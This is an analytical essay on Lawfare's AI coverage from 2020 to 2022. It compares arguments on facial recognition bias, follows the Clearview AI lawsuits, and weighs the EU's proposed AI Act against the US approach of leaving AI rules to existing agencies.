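# Lawfare's AI coverage before ChatGPT, 2020 to 2022

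## What Lawfare was and what it meant by AI in 2020

Lawfare is a US website of articles and podcasts on national security law and policy. Its name is an older term for the use of law as a weapon in conflict. Benjamin Wittes, a former editorial writer at The Washington Post, started it as a blog on 1 September 2010 with two law professors, Jack Goldsmith of Harvard and Robert Chesney of the University of Texas. The non-profit Lawfare Institute publishes the site, and from 2020 to 2022 did so in cooperation with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Between 2020 and OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Lawfare ran articles on facial recognition, accountability for automated decisions, the EU's plan for a general AI law, and competition with China over AI and the chips it runs on.

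In *Welcome to Lawfare* (2010), Wittes described the site's subject as the "nebulous zone" where efforts to protect the country meet its laws and legal institutions. In practice that meant counterterrorism: detention at Guantanamo, drone strikes, and surveillance by the National Security Agency (NSA). The first readers were mostly government lawyers. Chesney, Goldsmith and Wittes (2021), in *September 11 and the History of Lawfare*, recall that the subjects widened without any editorial decision. Writers followed their interests to Edward Snowden's leaks, then cybersecurity, then the 2016 election and Donald Trump's presidency, which brought in the general public. The article ends with a list of what the site should now cover, from cybersecurity and immigration to disinformation and climate change. The list omits AI, although a commission set up by Congress had delivered a long report on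 AI and national security six months earlier. The list is loose (it ends "and so much more"), so the omission is only weak evidence that the founders did not yet think of AI as a separate subject.

Lawfare had about two million visits in its first three years. *Lawfare Turns Ten* (Wittes, 2020) reported 6.2 million visits in the first eight months of 2020 alone, and podcasts that reached 1.4 million people a month.

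Lawfare lists its contributors as current and former officials, journalists, practising lawyers and academics, and it runs a programme for student writers. Think-tank fellows also wrote for the site, some with ties to Brookings. Wittes was a senior fellow there, and Jim Baker, a former general counsel of the FBI, held visiting fellowships at both Lawfare and Brookings in 2018. The journalist Glenn Greenwald accused the site of a courtier's mentality that served those in power. Chesney and colleagues recall that their early defence of a wartime legal framework against al-Qaeda pleased the Obama administration and repelled many scholars and advocates outside government. The contributors' backgrounds also matter for the AI articles, because a lawyer who has spent years advising an agency will tend to ask what the agency may do with a tool and under which safeguards, and less often whether it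 should have the tool at all.

Lawfare covered AI in several formats, which carry different weight. An explainer sets out what a law, rule or report says, while an argued article defends its author's position. Brookings also published some Lawfare articles on its own site, which gave them a second audience but added no evidence. Explaining and arguing can overlap. *Recent Developments in AI and National Security* (Gorman, 2022) is an explainer that mostly summarises other people's work, but its opening describes AI's implications for national security as "revolutionary", which is a judgement.

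Lawfare's podcasts were less formal than its articles. Some episodes were recordings of Brookings events, such as *Artificial Intelligence and Security*, a panel that included Jim Baker. The site also carried shows with their own hosts and tone. On the National Security Law Podcast, Chesney and Vladeck interviewed the chief defence counsel for the Guantanamo military commissions in *This Podcast Is VUCA!* (2020). The Cyberlaw Podcast was hosted by Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA who later wrote for Lawfare on bias in facial recognition. A typical episode combined an interview with a discussion of the week's news, including the host's opinions. In *Computers Will Soon Be Hacking Us. If They Aren't Already* (May 2021), for example, Stewart Baker talked with the security technologist Bruce Schneier about AI that could "hack" people by exploiting their mental shortcuts, or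 hack the law by finding loopholes in the tax code. Such episodes show what people in the field were worrying about, but they are weaker support for a claim than an article.

Lawfare was publishing about two articles a day by late 2022. It is hard to say how many were about AI, because Lawfare's topic index for AI lists titles without dates or yearly totals.

### What the word covered

An algorithm is a set of instructions that a computer follows. In an ordinary program, a person writes every rule, such as "refuse the loan if the applicant's debts exceed half of income". In machine learning, the computer works out the rule from examples, called training data.

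Suppose a bank has records of 10,000 old loans, each showing the borrower's income and debts and whether they repaid the loan. The program starts with arbitrary weights for income and debt and uses them to predict the outcome of each loan. It then compares the predictions with what happened and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the weights settle. A new applicant then gets a score, say an 80 percent chance of repayment, and someone at the bank has to decide what score is high enough to approve a loan. A face-matching system learns in a broadly similar way from photographs, and its score indicates how alike two faces are.

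This procedure creates two legal difficulties. First, the rule consists of numbers that nobody wrote, so an official who relies on it may be unable to give a refused applicant a reason. Second, any fault in the examples passes into the rule. For example, a program that predicts crime usually learns from arrest records, since nobody has a record of all crimes. If police patrol one district more heavily, its residents get higher risk scores even if they behave the same as everyone else.

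Jim Baker had told Lawfare's readers much of this before 2020. In the first part of *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he settled on a working definition of an AI system as one that takes in information, processes it in some meaningful way, learns from it and improves over time. Everything then in use was "narrow" AI, good at particular tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would be roughly as capable as a human at all kinds of tasks, did not exist as far as the public knew, and Baker noted that many scholars doubted it was possible.

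Baker's questions about narrow systems are a fair guide to what "AI" meant in Lawfare's later articles on policing and rights, which was systems that match faces, score people or sort cases. Baker asked why a system matches a face in a surveillance video to a mug shot, or why it rates one person as more likely than another to commit a crime, or as a bad credit risk. A system is "explainable", in Baker's terms, if a human can answer such questions, and a "black box" if not. Baker also contrasted black boxes with "ethical" systems, meaning those without unacceptable bias. This contrast is flawed, because a system that nobody can explain may still treat groups alike, and a tester can check by counting its errors for each group without looking inside. Baker did acknowledge that an explainable system can be biased.

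Lawfare's military and intelligence coverage used "AI" more broadly. Gorman defined it as a machine's ability to improve its chances of achieving its goals by acting on data from its surroundings, and credited most of the preceding decade's progress to deep learning, a form of machine learning that uses networks loosely inspired by the brain. Gorman's examples include software that estimates when a helicopter engine will fail, the analysis of images and foreign-language audio for intelligence agencies, and a system from the AI company DeepMind that cut the energy use of Alphabet's data centres by 15 percent. The article also summarises 26 news items and research papers from the winter of 2021–22. Most concern defence, intelligence or competition with China, and only one, on facial biometrics at the US border, is mainly about matching faces.

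Programs that write were a marginal topic in this coverage. Gorman mentions one, the system that The Washington Post used to produce news stories from data. In late 2022 Swain, Lawfare's digital strategist, had several such programs write about a judge's ruling in the dispute over documents at Trump's Mar-a-Lago estate, which the site's editors had already covered. Swain began the test some weeks before the excitement over ChatGPT and published the results on 16 December as *A.I. Programs Write for Lawfare on Judge Cannon's Ruling* (2022). One program produced gibberish. Another produced legible text that followed its sources so closely that Swain treated it as plagiarism. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, did best. With prompting at each stage, it wrote a readable and more or less accurate article that passed the site's plagiarism checker. But Swain could not get it to discuss the procedural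 rule on returning seized property or the test that courts apply before they step into such a dispute, which is what Lawfare readers would have wanted from the article. The trial was light-hearted and covered a single topic, but Swain was still judging the programs as possible writers for the site, and hardly discussed the legal questions they would raise for everyone else.

### Jim Baker's essays on AI and spying

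Baker's definitions were part of an argument about counterintelligence, the work of finding and stopping foreign spies. Baker reasoned that governments and companies will try to steal or corrupt one another's AI, and use their own against rivals, because so many of them believe AI will change the world. Since no free society can guard everything, Baker suggested that officials draw up a "heat map" of the country's AI assets, showing what is valuable, how exposed it is and what gaps remain.

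The second part of Baker's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018) listed intelligence targets, starting with data. Baker thought that even a crude algorithm could do very well with enough data. This changed the significance of thefts such as the breach at the Office of Personnel Management, the US government's personnel agency, which included Baker's own records. The stolen files described officials with security clearances, along with their families and friends, and a foreign intelligence service could search the files by machine for patterns and weaknesses. The other targets were algorithms, fast computers, sensors, robots and the few people able to build AI systems, and the essay called for immigration rules that would attract and keep such people. It also warned that AGI in an adversary's hands would be an existential threat to the United States.

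The third essay, Baker's *Counterintelligence Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), turned from theft to how adversaries could use AI. In it he recalled a meeting in about 2002 with John Poindexter, the retired admiral who ran Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon programme to search large amounts of data about people in the United States for signs of terrorism. A public outcry ended the programme, but Baker thought that many governments and companies now wanted something like it, and that adversaries with enough data and computing power would come to understand Americans, predict their behaviour and then manipulate it. He also quoted a more concrete warning from the law professor Ashley Deeks that facial recognition in Chinese streets would make Western agents easier to follow and could expose the Chinese citizens who work with them.

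The argument about theft is stronger because it depends only on states believing that AI is valuable, so it holds even if the technology disappoints. The argument about manipulation depends on a much larger assumption, that outsiders can use data about people's habits to predict what they will do and steer them reliably. Baker asked whether adversaries could gain that kind of understanding, answered "Of course they would", and offered mainly the example of targeted advertising. Baker admitted not knowing whether AI had played any part in the Russian influence campaign around the 2016 election, which is the obvious test case.

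Baker's order of targets is also open to question. He listed fast computers but put data first, and worried that the United States was leaking it. Four years later, the US government targeted chips when it moved to slow China's progress in AI.

### The events that the coverage followed

Baker had dealt with bias and explanation as background to a piece about spies. From 2020 a run of events gave Lawfare's writers reason to treat such questions as subjects in themselves, and to return to China with actual policies to discuss:

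- January 2020: The New York Times reported that a little-known company, Clearview AI, was selling police a face-search tool built on photos from the web.
- 1 March 2021: the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), the body that Congress had set up, delivered its final report.
- 21 April 2021: the European Commission proposed the AI Act, a general law on AI for the EU.
- October 2022: the White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles without legal force.
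- 7 October 2022: the US Commerce Department announced controls on exports to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them.
- 30 November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### Lawfare's AI coverage since

AI is more prominent at Lawfare now than it was in 2020. In July 2025 Frazier and Rozenshtein launched *Scaling Laws* (2025), a podcast on AI law and policy that Lawfare produces with the University of Texas School of Law. On one page of Lawfare's *Latest in Cybersecurity & Tech* from about August 2026, seven of the twelve entries concern AI or are episodes of that podcast. The questions have changed too. In August 2026 *How to Design a Better AI Regulator* (2026), by Klonick, Nguyen and colleagues, discussed a proposed US standards body for the most capable AI models. It would be based on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government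 oversight. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations warned that allies would not trust a body that answered only to Washington and the leading companies. Elham Tabassi, formerly of the US government's standards institute, had a more basic objection. Scientists more or less knew how to run a trial when the United States set up its drug regulator, Tabassi argued, whereas an AI regulator would have to develop its tests while using them. Tabassi also argued that once a test decides which models may be sold, companies will train their models to pass it.

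## Facial recognition: bias, error and Clearview AI

Two Lawfare articles took opposite sides on facial recognition. Sam duPont (2020), in *On Facial Recognition, the U.S. Isn't China—Yet*, argued that US law did almost nothing to stop police from abusing it. Stewart Baker (2022), in *The Flawed Claims About Bias in Facial Recognition*, argued that a "moral panic" over bias was depriving governments of a good tool. The two articles often discussed different tasks and kinds of error.

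### Two tasks and two errors

A face-matching program turns each photo into a list of numbers and compares the lists to score how alike two faces are. The operator sets a threshold, and the program reports a match when the score reaches it. In one-to-one matching, the program compares a face with one photo, as at a passport gate. In one-to-many search, it compares the face with every photo in a database to identify the person.

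A false match occurs when a facial recognition system matches photos of two different people. A false non-match occurs when it fails to match two photos of the same person. Raising the similarity threshold for a match reduces false matches but increases false non-matches. At a passport gate, a false non-match delays a traveller, who can usually try again, while a false match lets an impostor through. In a police search, a false match can put an innocent person under suspicion.

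Searching a larger database can also produce more false matches. Suppose a program makes one false match per million comparisons, and police search for someone whose photo is not in the database. A search of 1 million photos yields about one false match on average, and a search of 3 billion yields about 3,000. The operator could reduce that number with a much stricter threshold, but would then miss more true matches. These figures assume that the error rate per comparison stays fixed, which is not true of every program. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) of NIST, the US government's standards institute, found in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* that several search programs produced hardly any more false matches as the database grew.

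### duPont's case for limits

duPont, then at the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, wrote during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. No federal law governed the use of facial recognition. The FBI and the immigration police could search passport and visa photos, and state driver's licence photos as well. Eight cities in California and Massachusetts had banned government use altogether.

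duPont worried about both the errors facial recognition makes and the harm it could do even if it were flawless. duPont cited research that found more mistakes on dark-skinned women, and warned that a biased airport scanner would send darker-skinned travellers to longer queues. Accurate matching would still pick out Black suspects more readily than white ones, because police search mug shots, where heavily policed groups probably appear too often. Combined with cameras everywhere, it would also let police follow anyone all the time, and people who expect that may stay away from protests.

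duPont looked for options short of a full ban and took Washington state's 2020 law as a starting point. Under it, an agency must publish a report on how it will use the technology, test it in working conditions, and have a person review any decision with serious effects. Live scanning needs a warrant, except in emergencies or to find a missing person. (The EU's proposal to limit live scanning by police came ten months later.) duPont would also have banned facial recognition in police body cameras and removed the mug shots of people whom no court had found guilty.

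The comparison with China is the weaker part of the article. duPont reports that the Minneapolis police were customers of Clearview AI, but gives no case of police using the tool on protesters. In the evidence on bias, duPont also wrongly describes a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru as a test of facial recognition. It tested programs that guess a person's sex from a photo. Grother and colleagues complained that people kept citing such studies against face matching, which is a different task.

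### Baker's case against the bans

Stewart Baker had made up his mind about bias well before 2022. In *Is CCPA short for 'Law of Unintended Consequences'?* (Baker, 2020), an episode of his Cyberlaw Podcast, he called himself a sceptic, "to put it mildly", about claims of bias in AI hiring tools. He had also spent more than three years as the first head of the Department of Homeland Security's policy office, as his biography below the article discloses. Some of his evidence comes from two of that department's agencies, which he said he knew well.

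Baker accepts that facial recognition was once less accurate for women and Black people. In a 2012 study, the best commercial systems matched about 94.5 percent of photos correctly for men, white people or the middle-aged, but 89.5 percent for women and 88.7 percent for Black people. He attributes the gaps largely to two technical faults: developers trained the programs on too few minority faces, and photographers lit darker skin badly.

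He then argues that engineers have mostly fixed these faults. In NIST's 2018 tests, error rates were below 0.2 percent in good conditions. At US Customs and Border Protection, the error rate for women fell from 1.7 percent in a 2017 pilot to 0.2 percent in 2019, and race had a "negligible" effect.

People can catch the harm that remains. An investigating officer can look at the two photos before acting on a match, and a border officer can question a traveller whom the machine fails to recognise. Baker compares this with medicine. When a drug works less well in women, doctors change the dose or add a warning, and nobody bans the drug as sexist.

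He concludes that the restrictions, which he counts in a "host of cities" and at least five states, give up a useful tool to prevent a small and manageable harm. He thinks they also do strategic harm, because accusations of racism made the technology a reputational risk for IBM, Microsoft and Amazon, which left the market mainly to Chinese and Russian firms.

Much of this argument could hold without its history of the bias. Where the accuracy gaps came from and how fast they were closing would matter much less if human checks reliably caught false matches.

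### Where the gaps came from and whether they shrank

Training data is a plausible cause. Grother and colleagues found that several programs developed in China, unlike most others, made few false matches on East Asian faces. Baker's explanation is that minorities are scarce in the data because they are scarce in the population, but this cannot apply to women, who are about half the population. The collections may be lopsided for other reasons. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, from the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, describes an influential early collection of captioned news photos in which 77.5 percent of the images showed men. It also cites experiments in which balanced training data did not equalise the results.

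Lighting explains false non-matches better than false matches. In the NIST study, Black faces had the lowest rate of false non-matches in standardised mug shots, but people born in Africa and the Caribbean had higher rates than others in poorer photos from border crossings. That pattern fits Baker's account well. False matches don't, because the differences between groups also appeared in good photos.

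Grother and colleagues ran 189 programs on 18.27 million photos of 8.49 million people. Their main finding was about false matches, whose rates often differed between groups by a factor of ten and sometimes by more than a hundred. False non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. With good photos from immigration applications, false match rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for eastern Europeans. With US mug shots, they were highest for American Indians and also raised for Black and Asian people. Women had two to five times as many false matches as men.

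Baker mentions none of this, although NIST published it two years before his article and he quotes other NIST tests. His 2012 figures measure how often a system found the right person, so the failures are false non-matches. His border figures come from one-to-one matching, which he admits is the easiest test. The border agency also had no data on race and used citizenship instead, which cannot reveal a gap between Black and white Americans. He is also wrong that the charge of racism rests on data from the technology's early years. duPont's article in the same publication cited research from 2018 and 2019, including NIST's.

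The best reply on Baker's side is *The Critics Were Wrong*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. It points out that NIST tests anything a developer submits, including laboratory prototypes, and argues that governments should buy only the best. For some highly accurate search programs, NIST could not detect any difference in false matches between groups. It also tested 17 leading one-to-one programs, set to make one false match per 10,000 comparisons of white men. More than half made three or fewer per 10,000 for Black men, Asian men and white women, which is up to three times the rate for white men but still very low.

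ITIF also estimated what this would mean in San Diego, where agencies ran about 25,000 searches of 1.8 million mug shots in 2018. If half the people searched for were in the database, one of the best programs would have produced 13 false matches and missed 33 true ones. The estimate assumes that San Diego's photos were as good as NIST's, which included no images from surveillance video.

Later results support both sides. The federation reports that errors on NIST's tests have roughly halved every two years, so the absolute gap between groups has narrowed, much as Baker expected, but the ratios between their error rates have not reliably fallen. In figures from March 2025, the ten best one-to-one programs made on average about 23 times as many false matches on West Africans as on eastern Europeans. Some companies had reduced the ratio from one version to the next, while at others it had grown.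 These figures are uncertain because wrongly labelled photos can inflate them, and the chief scientist of one leading company puts the racial gap in practice at about 1.5 times. Even a large ratio between two tiny error rates hardly matters for unlocking a phone, but it matters more with a blurred still from a shop camera, where errors are already common.

### Whether a human check is enough

Baker thinks weak matches rarely reach an officer, because the software reports a match only when it assigns a high probability, often 95 percent. But Grother and colleagues describe investigations in which the threshold is zero and the program always returns a fixed number of candidates, such as 50, even if the right person isn't in the database. In these searches, differences between groups in the program's false match rate have no effect, which supports Baker's argument about bias, but the result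 depends on the person who reviews the 50 faces.

A program's confidence score is also not necessarily the true chance that a match is right. The federation cites a test by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) in which Amazon's program wrongly matched 28 members of Congress, disproportionately people of colour, to mug shots. The ACLU used the default confidence threshold of 80 percent. Amazon replied that its documentation recommended 99 percent for police work.

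The federation quotes Baker's passage on human checks, crediting it only to "one commentator", and answers it with research on how well people recognise faces. People tend to fail on the same hard photos as the machines, and they are worse at recognising faces of races other than their own. Adding a person's judgement can make the result less accurate.

Robert Williams's case shows how this happens. Police ran a search on poor surveillance video of a theft, in which a shadow obscured the thief's face, and the program returned Williams as a possible match. They had no witness, so they showed the video to an employee of the shop's insurance company, who picked Williams out of a set of photos. Nobody checked his alibi before the arrest. Baker names photo arrays among the existing safeguards, but after a machine search they are weaker than they seem, because the search has already picked out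 people who resemble the suspect from a large database. A witness may choose the same person because of that resemblance, so the choice adds little independent evidence.

Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after a facial recognition search on a grainy image of a hooded man. Police had steered the victim towards identifying him. New York's police have stricter rules, under which a match alone is not grounds for arrest. They still arrested Trevis Williams after a victim picked him from a photo line-up, although he was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man the victim had described.

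The federation counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026, mostly of Black people. Baker wrote that there had been very few, and nine is few compared with the 2,878 arrests New York's police made from facial recognition searches in the first five years. The true number may be higher, because a defendant who never learns of the search can't challenge it. Maryland needed a law to make sure defence lawyers are told.

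Baker is probably right that procedures can reduce the harm faster than better programs can, and the federation agrees. But he is wrong to suggest that an officer's "own judgment, and eyesight" might be enough. A better check uses evidence that has nothing to do with the face, such as an alibi or the suspect's height. Detroit now requires corroborating evidence before police put someone found by facial recognition in a line-up. Like Baker, duPont calls for human review without saying what the reviewer should look at.

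Baker's argument is much stronger at the border, where officers control the lighting, the traveller cooperates, and a false non-match usually leads to a second attempt or a few questions.

### The bans and the foreign competitors

Baker cites a 2019 NIST ranking of one-to-one facial recognition programs, in which Chinese and Russian companies took the top six places, as evidence that the United States was losing the market. But IBM, Microsoft and Amazon pulled back in June 2020, as duPont reported that month, so their departure cannot explain a lead that already existed. NIST's rankings also measure accuracy, not sales.

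Baker feared that the United States might have "permanently ceded" the business. That has not happened in American policing. The federation lists Clearview, a US company, among the suppliers that federal and local agencies use most. Neither source shows whether Chinese and Russian firms have done better elsewhere.

He also doesn't estimate how many crimes go unsolved because of the bans. New York's 2,878 arrests suggest that some do, but not every arrest leads to a conviction, and police would have solved some of those cases anyway.

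San Francisco and Boston still ban police use of facial recognition, and Portland, Oregon, bans private use in public places. Montana and Utah require police to get a warrant, and Maryland allows searches only for certain serious crimes. These state rules are closer to duPont's list than to the outright bans that Baker attacked. About a tenth of US police departments now use the technology.

### Clearview AI

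Clearview built its database by copying photos from Facebook, YouTube, Twitter, Instagram, Venmo and many other sites. The US magazine Reason (2021) put the total at over three billion photos and reported that neither the sites nor the people who posted them had given permission. The software turns each face into a "faceprint", a list of numbers used for matching. A customer uploads a photo of a stranger and gets back the images whose faceprints match. The company now claims to have more than 70 billion images. At the error rate in the example above, one search of that many images would produce about 70,000 false matches.

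duPont and Baker both mention Clearview only in passing. duPont thought that a right to be let alone should cover faceprints taken without consent. Baker noted that Clearview was the highest-ranked US company in NIST's tests and that Western countries had widely sanctioned its practices, but did not pursue the point. It is an awkward one for him, because better matching does nothing to answer an objection about consent. On his podcast in January 2020 he had predicted that someone would sue Clearview for breaking websites' terms of service. The lawsuits came, but the main one in Illinois relied on a privacy law.

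That law, the Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, requires a company to notify people and get their written consent before it takes their faceprints. The ACLU and several other groups sued Clearview in an Illinois court on 28 May 2020. Clearview hired Floyd Abrams, a well-known First Amendment lawyer, and argued that its whole process, from copying photos to delivering results, was constitutionally protected expression. Tech Policy Press' *The First Amendment Should Protect Us from Facial Recognition Technologies* sets out this claim. The argument has some force, since journalists and researchers also collect and analyse public information. The ACLU answered that taking a faceprint is conduct, like extracting someone's DNA from a water bottle, and differs from publishing a photo.

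The plaintiffs also argued that even if the law did affect speech, the court should apply intermediate scrutiny, according to *ACLU v Clearview AI, Inc*, an entry in DAIL's database of AI lawsuits. Under that test, a state needs an important purpose and a rule reasonably fitted to it. Strict scrutiny, the harder test, requires a compelling purpose and a narrowly drawn rule.

Lawfare addressed the constitutional question in a podcast, *Twitter, Facial Recognition and the First Amendment* (Patja, Douek and colleagues, 2021). The guests, Jameel Jaffer and Ramya Krishnan of the Knight First Amendment Institute, discussed how the law might adapt to cases that don't fit neatly into its existing categories.

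The court refused to dismiss the suit on 27 August 2021, but the two sides settled in May 2022, before it decided who was right. Clearview accepted a permanent nationwide ban on giving most businesses and other private parties access to its database, and agreed to deny access to everyone in Illinois, including the police, for five years. The Record reported that it could still sell to government clients in other states. The settlement therefore did not affect most of the police use that worried duPont, and it ended the case before a higher court could rule on the First Amendment defence.

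Other cases are still open. In one class action, Clearview offered the people in its database a stake of roughly 23 percent in the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Privacy Equity Deal Could Collapse on Process Issue* (2026). A federal appeals court threw out approval of the deal on 13 July 2026. The Illinois State Bar Association's *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* explains that the judges objected to the procedure but accepted that class members could be paid in shares. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that backed the appeal, says the fault was that nobody had properly represented the nationwide class. A California court has scheduled a jury trial in another suit for March 2027, according to Biometric Update's *No end in sight for Clearview's US biometric data privacy lawsuits*.

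Britain's Court of Appeal scheduled a hearing for 19 to 21 October 2026 on the data protection regulator's £7.5 million fine against Clearview AI, Rijo (2026) reported in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*. Clearview argues that its search tool does not monitor anyone's behaviour. It also says that an order to delete data could end its business, Burt (2026) reported in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*.

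## Accountability for algorithms: the EU's general law and the US agency approach

The Illinois law that the ACLU used against Clearview protects biometric data such as faceprints, but it doesn't help people whom a program has turned down for a loan or a job. Algorithmic accountability is a broader idea that covers rules requiring those who build or use automated decision systems to disclose, test and answer for their effects. The EU set out to write such rules in one general law. The United States mostly left them to existing agencies, each within its own field, which is known as the sectoral approach.

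In *Machines Learn That Brussels Writes the Rules*, MacCarthy and Propp (2021) gave Lawfare's readers a first assessment of the EU's proposed AI Act on 28 April 2021, a week after the European Commission, the EU's executive, released it. They considered the proposal a thoughtful start with some surprising gaps. Gaumond (2021) built on their article with a longer explainer, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, on 4 June.

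The Commission at first considered a sectoral approach of its own. It consulted about 1,200 people and organisations on a February 2020 white paper, and Gaumond reports that their comments persuaded it to cover almost every high-risk use outside the military.

### What counted as AI, and what counted as risky

The proposal defined an AI system as software that developers built with at least one technique from an attached list and that can produce outputs, such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, for goals set by people. The list included machine learning, hand-written expert rules and ordinary statistics. Critics complained that the EU wanted to regulate Bayesian estimation, a mathematical method.

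Gaumond answered with two examples, a Bayesian spam filter and a Bayesian system that decides which emergency-room patients to treat first. A Bayesian program starts with a probability and revises it as evidence comes in. Suppose 40 percent of a company's email is junk, and the word "lottery" appears in 5 percent of junk messages but only 0.1 percent of the others. Out of 100,000 messages, 2,000 junk ones and 60 genuine ones contain the word, so a message containing it has about a 97 percent chance (2,000/2,060) of being junk. A hospital can use the same arithmetic to estimate the chance that a patient with chest pain is having a heart attack. The proposal would create no new duties for the spam filter but probably would for the triage system.

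The definition of an AI system determined only which software the law covered, and the duties depended on how that software was used. One advantage of a broad definition is that a lender can't escape the rules by scoring applicants with an older statistical method. Gaumond accepted that it also left developers unsure of their legal position. The European Commission has since published guidelines on what counts as an AI system, according to its *AI Act* web page.

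The risk-based approach sorted uses into four levels:

| Level of risk | Examples | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring by public authorities; a talking doll that urges a child into danger | Ban |
| High | Credit scoring; hiring software; safety parts of medical devices | Duties before and after sale |
| Limited | Chatbots; deepfakes | People must be told |
| Minimal | Spam filters; video games | No new duties, but voluntary codes of conduct |

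High-risk systems were either safety components of products that the EU already regulated, such as machinery and toys, or stand-alone systems in eight listed areas, including education, employment, credit and public benefits, policing, migration and the courts.

The company that develops such a system, called the provider, would have to use relevant and representative data, write technical documentation, build in automatic logs, and tell customers how accurate the system is and where it fails. It would also have to design the system so that a person can oversee it. That person must know the system's main limits, notice when it malfunctions, avoid trusting it too readily, and be able to override or stop it. Gaumond explains that the overseer need not understand how the system reached a particular decision.

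A stop button is a practical way around the black-box problem that Jim Baker raised in 2018, but it gives the overseer no independent evidence about the case. The lack of such evidence is why human checks on face matches are so weak.

### Companies that check themselves

Providers of most stand-alone systems would do their own conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the rules. They would then sign a declaration, attach the CE mark that many products in Europe carry, and start selling. The procedure would be stricter for systems that identify people at a distance, mainly by their faces, which would need either an outside assessor or compliance with official technical standards.

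MacCarthy and Propp thought this much less protective than it looked. The public would see a mark but no report, and the company could keep even the declaration private. MacCarthy and Propp went slightly too far in suggesting that regulators would also have nothing to review, since by their own account national authorities could demand the technical documentation and, if necessary, the source code. A regulator could therefore investigate a complaint properly. But the person with most reason to complain might never hear of the system, because the proposal contained no general duty to tell people that a program had been used to assess them for a job, a loan or a benefit.

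MacCarthy and Propp found two more gaps. The preamble discussed bias at length, but the articles never clearly required providers to test whether their systems treated protected groups differently. The high-risk list also left out the algorithms behind social media, search and app stores, so Big Tech emerged "virtually unscathed". The likely reason, they wrote, was that the Commission was already pursuing the large platforms through two other laws, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act.

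A company could face a fine of up to €30 million or 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher, for a banned practice or a breach of the data rules. A firm with a turnover of €10 billion would risk a fine of €600 million. Other breaches carried fines of up to €20 million or 4 percent.

### Live facial recognition and its three exceptions

The proposal banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, and then allowed it in three situations:

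- to search for particular victims of crime, or for missing children
- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack
- to find, identify or prosecute someone suspected of any of 32 listed offences

A judge or an independent authority would have to approve each use, though in an emergency approval could come later. Gaumond warned that these supposedly narrow exceptions were broad, since the listed offences included environmental and computer crime as well as terrorism and rape.

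The ban also did not apply to private companies, which could use live recognition if they met the high-risk rules. MacCarthy and Propp noticed that it did not appear to cover police searches of stored pictures either. Police found Robert Williams through stored shop video, so the ban would not have prevented his arrest.

This was a political compromise. While drafting the white paper, the Commission had considered a five-year moratorium on the technology in public places. France, Finland, the Czech Republic and Denmark wanted to keep it for serious security reasons, while most members of the public who answered the Commission's survey wanted a ban. Gaumond thought the outcome made it harder for the EU to present itself as the champion of fundamental rights, because several American cities had gone further.

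### Engler's case for leaving it to agencies

The White House released its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights on 4 October 2022. Within days Alex Engler, a fellow at Brookings, assessed it for Lawfare in *The AI Bill of Rights Makes Uneven Progress on Algorithmic Protections* (2022), which Brookings republished on 21 November. The Blueprint's five principles are that automated systems should be safe and effective, avoid discrimination, respect privacy, come with notice and an explanation, and offer people a human alternative.

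None of this is binding, and critics called it toothless. Engler replied that the White House science office, which wrote it, was never going to have teeth. Agencies could enforce rules, and he listed what they were already doing:

- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was proposing rules on commercial surveillance, and had ordered companies to delete algorithms after illegal data practices.
- The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law against discrimination at work, had issued guidance on hiring software and disabled applicants.
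- The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had declared that lenders must explain a refusal of credit even when an AI system made the decision.
- The health department was reviewing racial bias in health care algorithms.
- The education department was preparing a report on AI in teaching.
- The housing department was leading work on unfair property valuations.

Property valuation is Engler's best example. Automated valuation programs make larger errors in mainly Black neighbourhoods, but the programs are only part of the reason homes there are valued unfairly. A housing agency can address the programs and the other causes together. Pressure from fair-housing groups had also given its officials a motive to act. An agency that takes on one such problem at a time can hire data scientists and learn from each case, instead of issuing sweeping rules for systems it doesn't quite understand.

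Engler objected to the EU's method because an algorithm is a process by which a computer makes a decision, and people can use one for practically any decision. Universal rules for algorithms are therefore close to universal rules for decisions, and the same law has to suit lifts, hiring software and mortgages. He also warned that once the law passed, European regulators and standards bodies might be "suddenly handed the enormous task" of overseeing AI across whole sectors.

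The philosophical half of this is less damaging than it sounds. Most of the EU proposal's duties concerned procedure, such as checking data, keeping logs and reporting error rates, rather than decisions such as whom a bank should lend to. A law can sensibly impose those procedures on very different systems. But the proposal also required a level of accuracy appropriate to a system's purpose, and somebody has to decide what is appropriate for a program that sorts CVs and for one that guides a surgical robot. The EU left much of that to technical standards, where Engler's difficulty returns.

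### The fields that agencies left alone

The obvious objection to Engler is that a voluntary approach led by agencies leaves whole fields untouched, and most of the evidence for it comes from Engler himself. The gap was worst in policing. Engler read the Blueprint's opening disclaimer as making its non-binding principles especially non-binding for law enforcement, and nobody from law enforcement spoke at the launch. On worker surveillance, the labour department's only project concerned the monitoring of people trying to organise a union. Engler noted that the workplace safety agency could have issued guidance on the health effects of surveillance tools, but the Blueprint did not mention it.

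The government also knew very little about its own systems. An executive order from the last weeks of Donald Trump's first term directed civilian agencies to list their unclassified uses of AI. The officials in charge of the inventory required only the department, the system's name and a description. Almost every department provided nothing more, so the public could not learn where the data came from, what the system predicted, or whether anyone could opt out.

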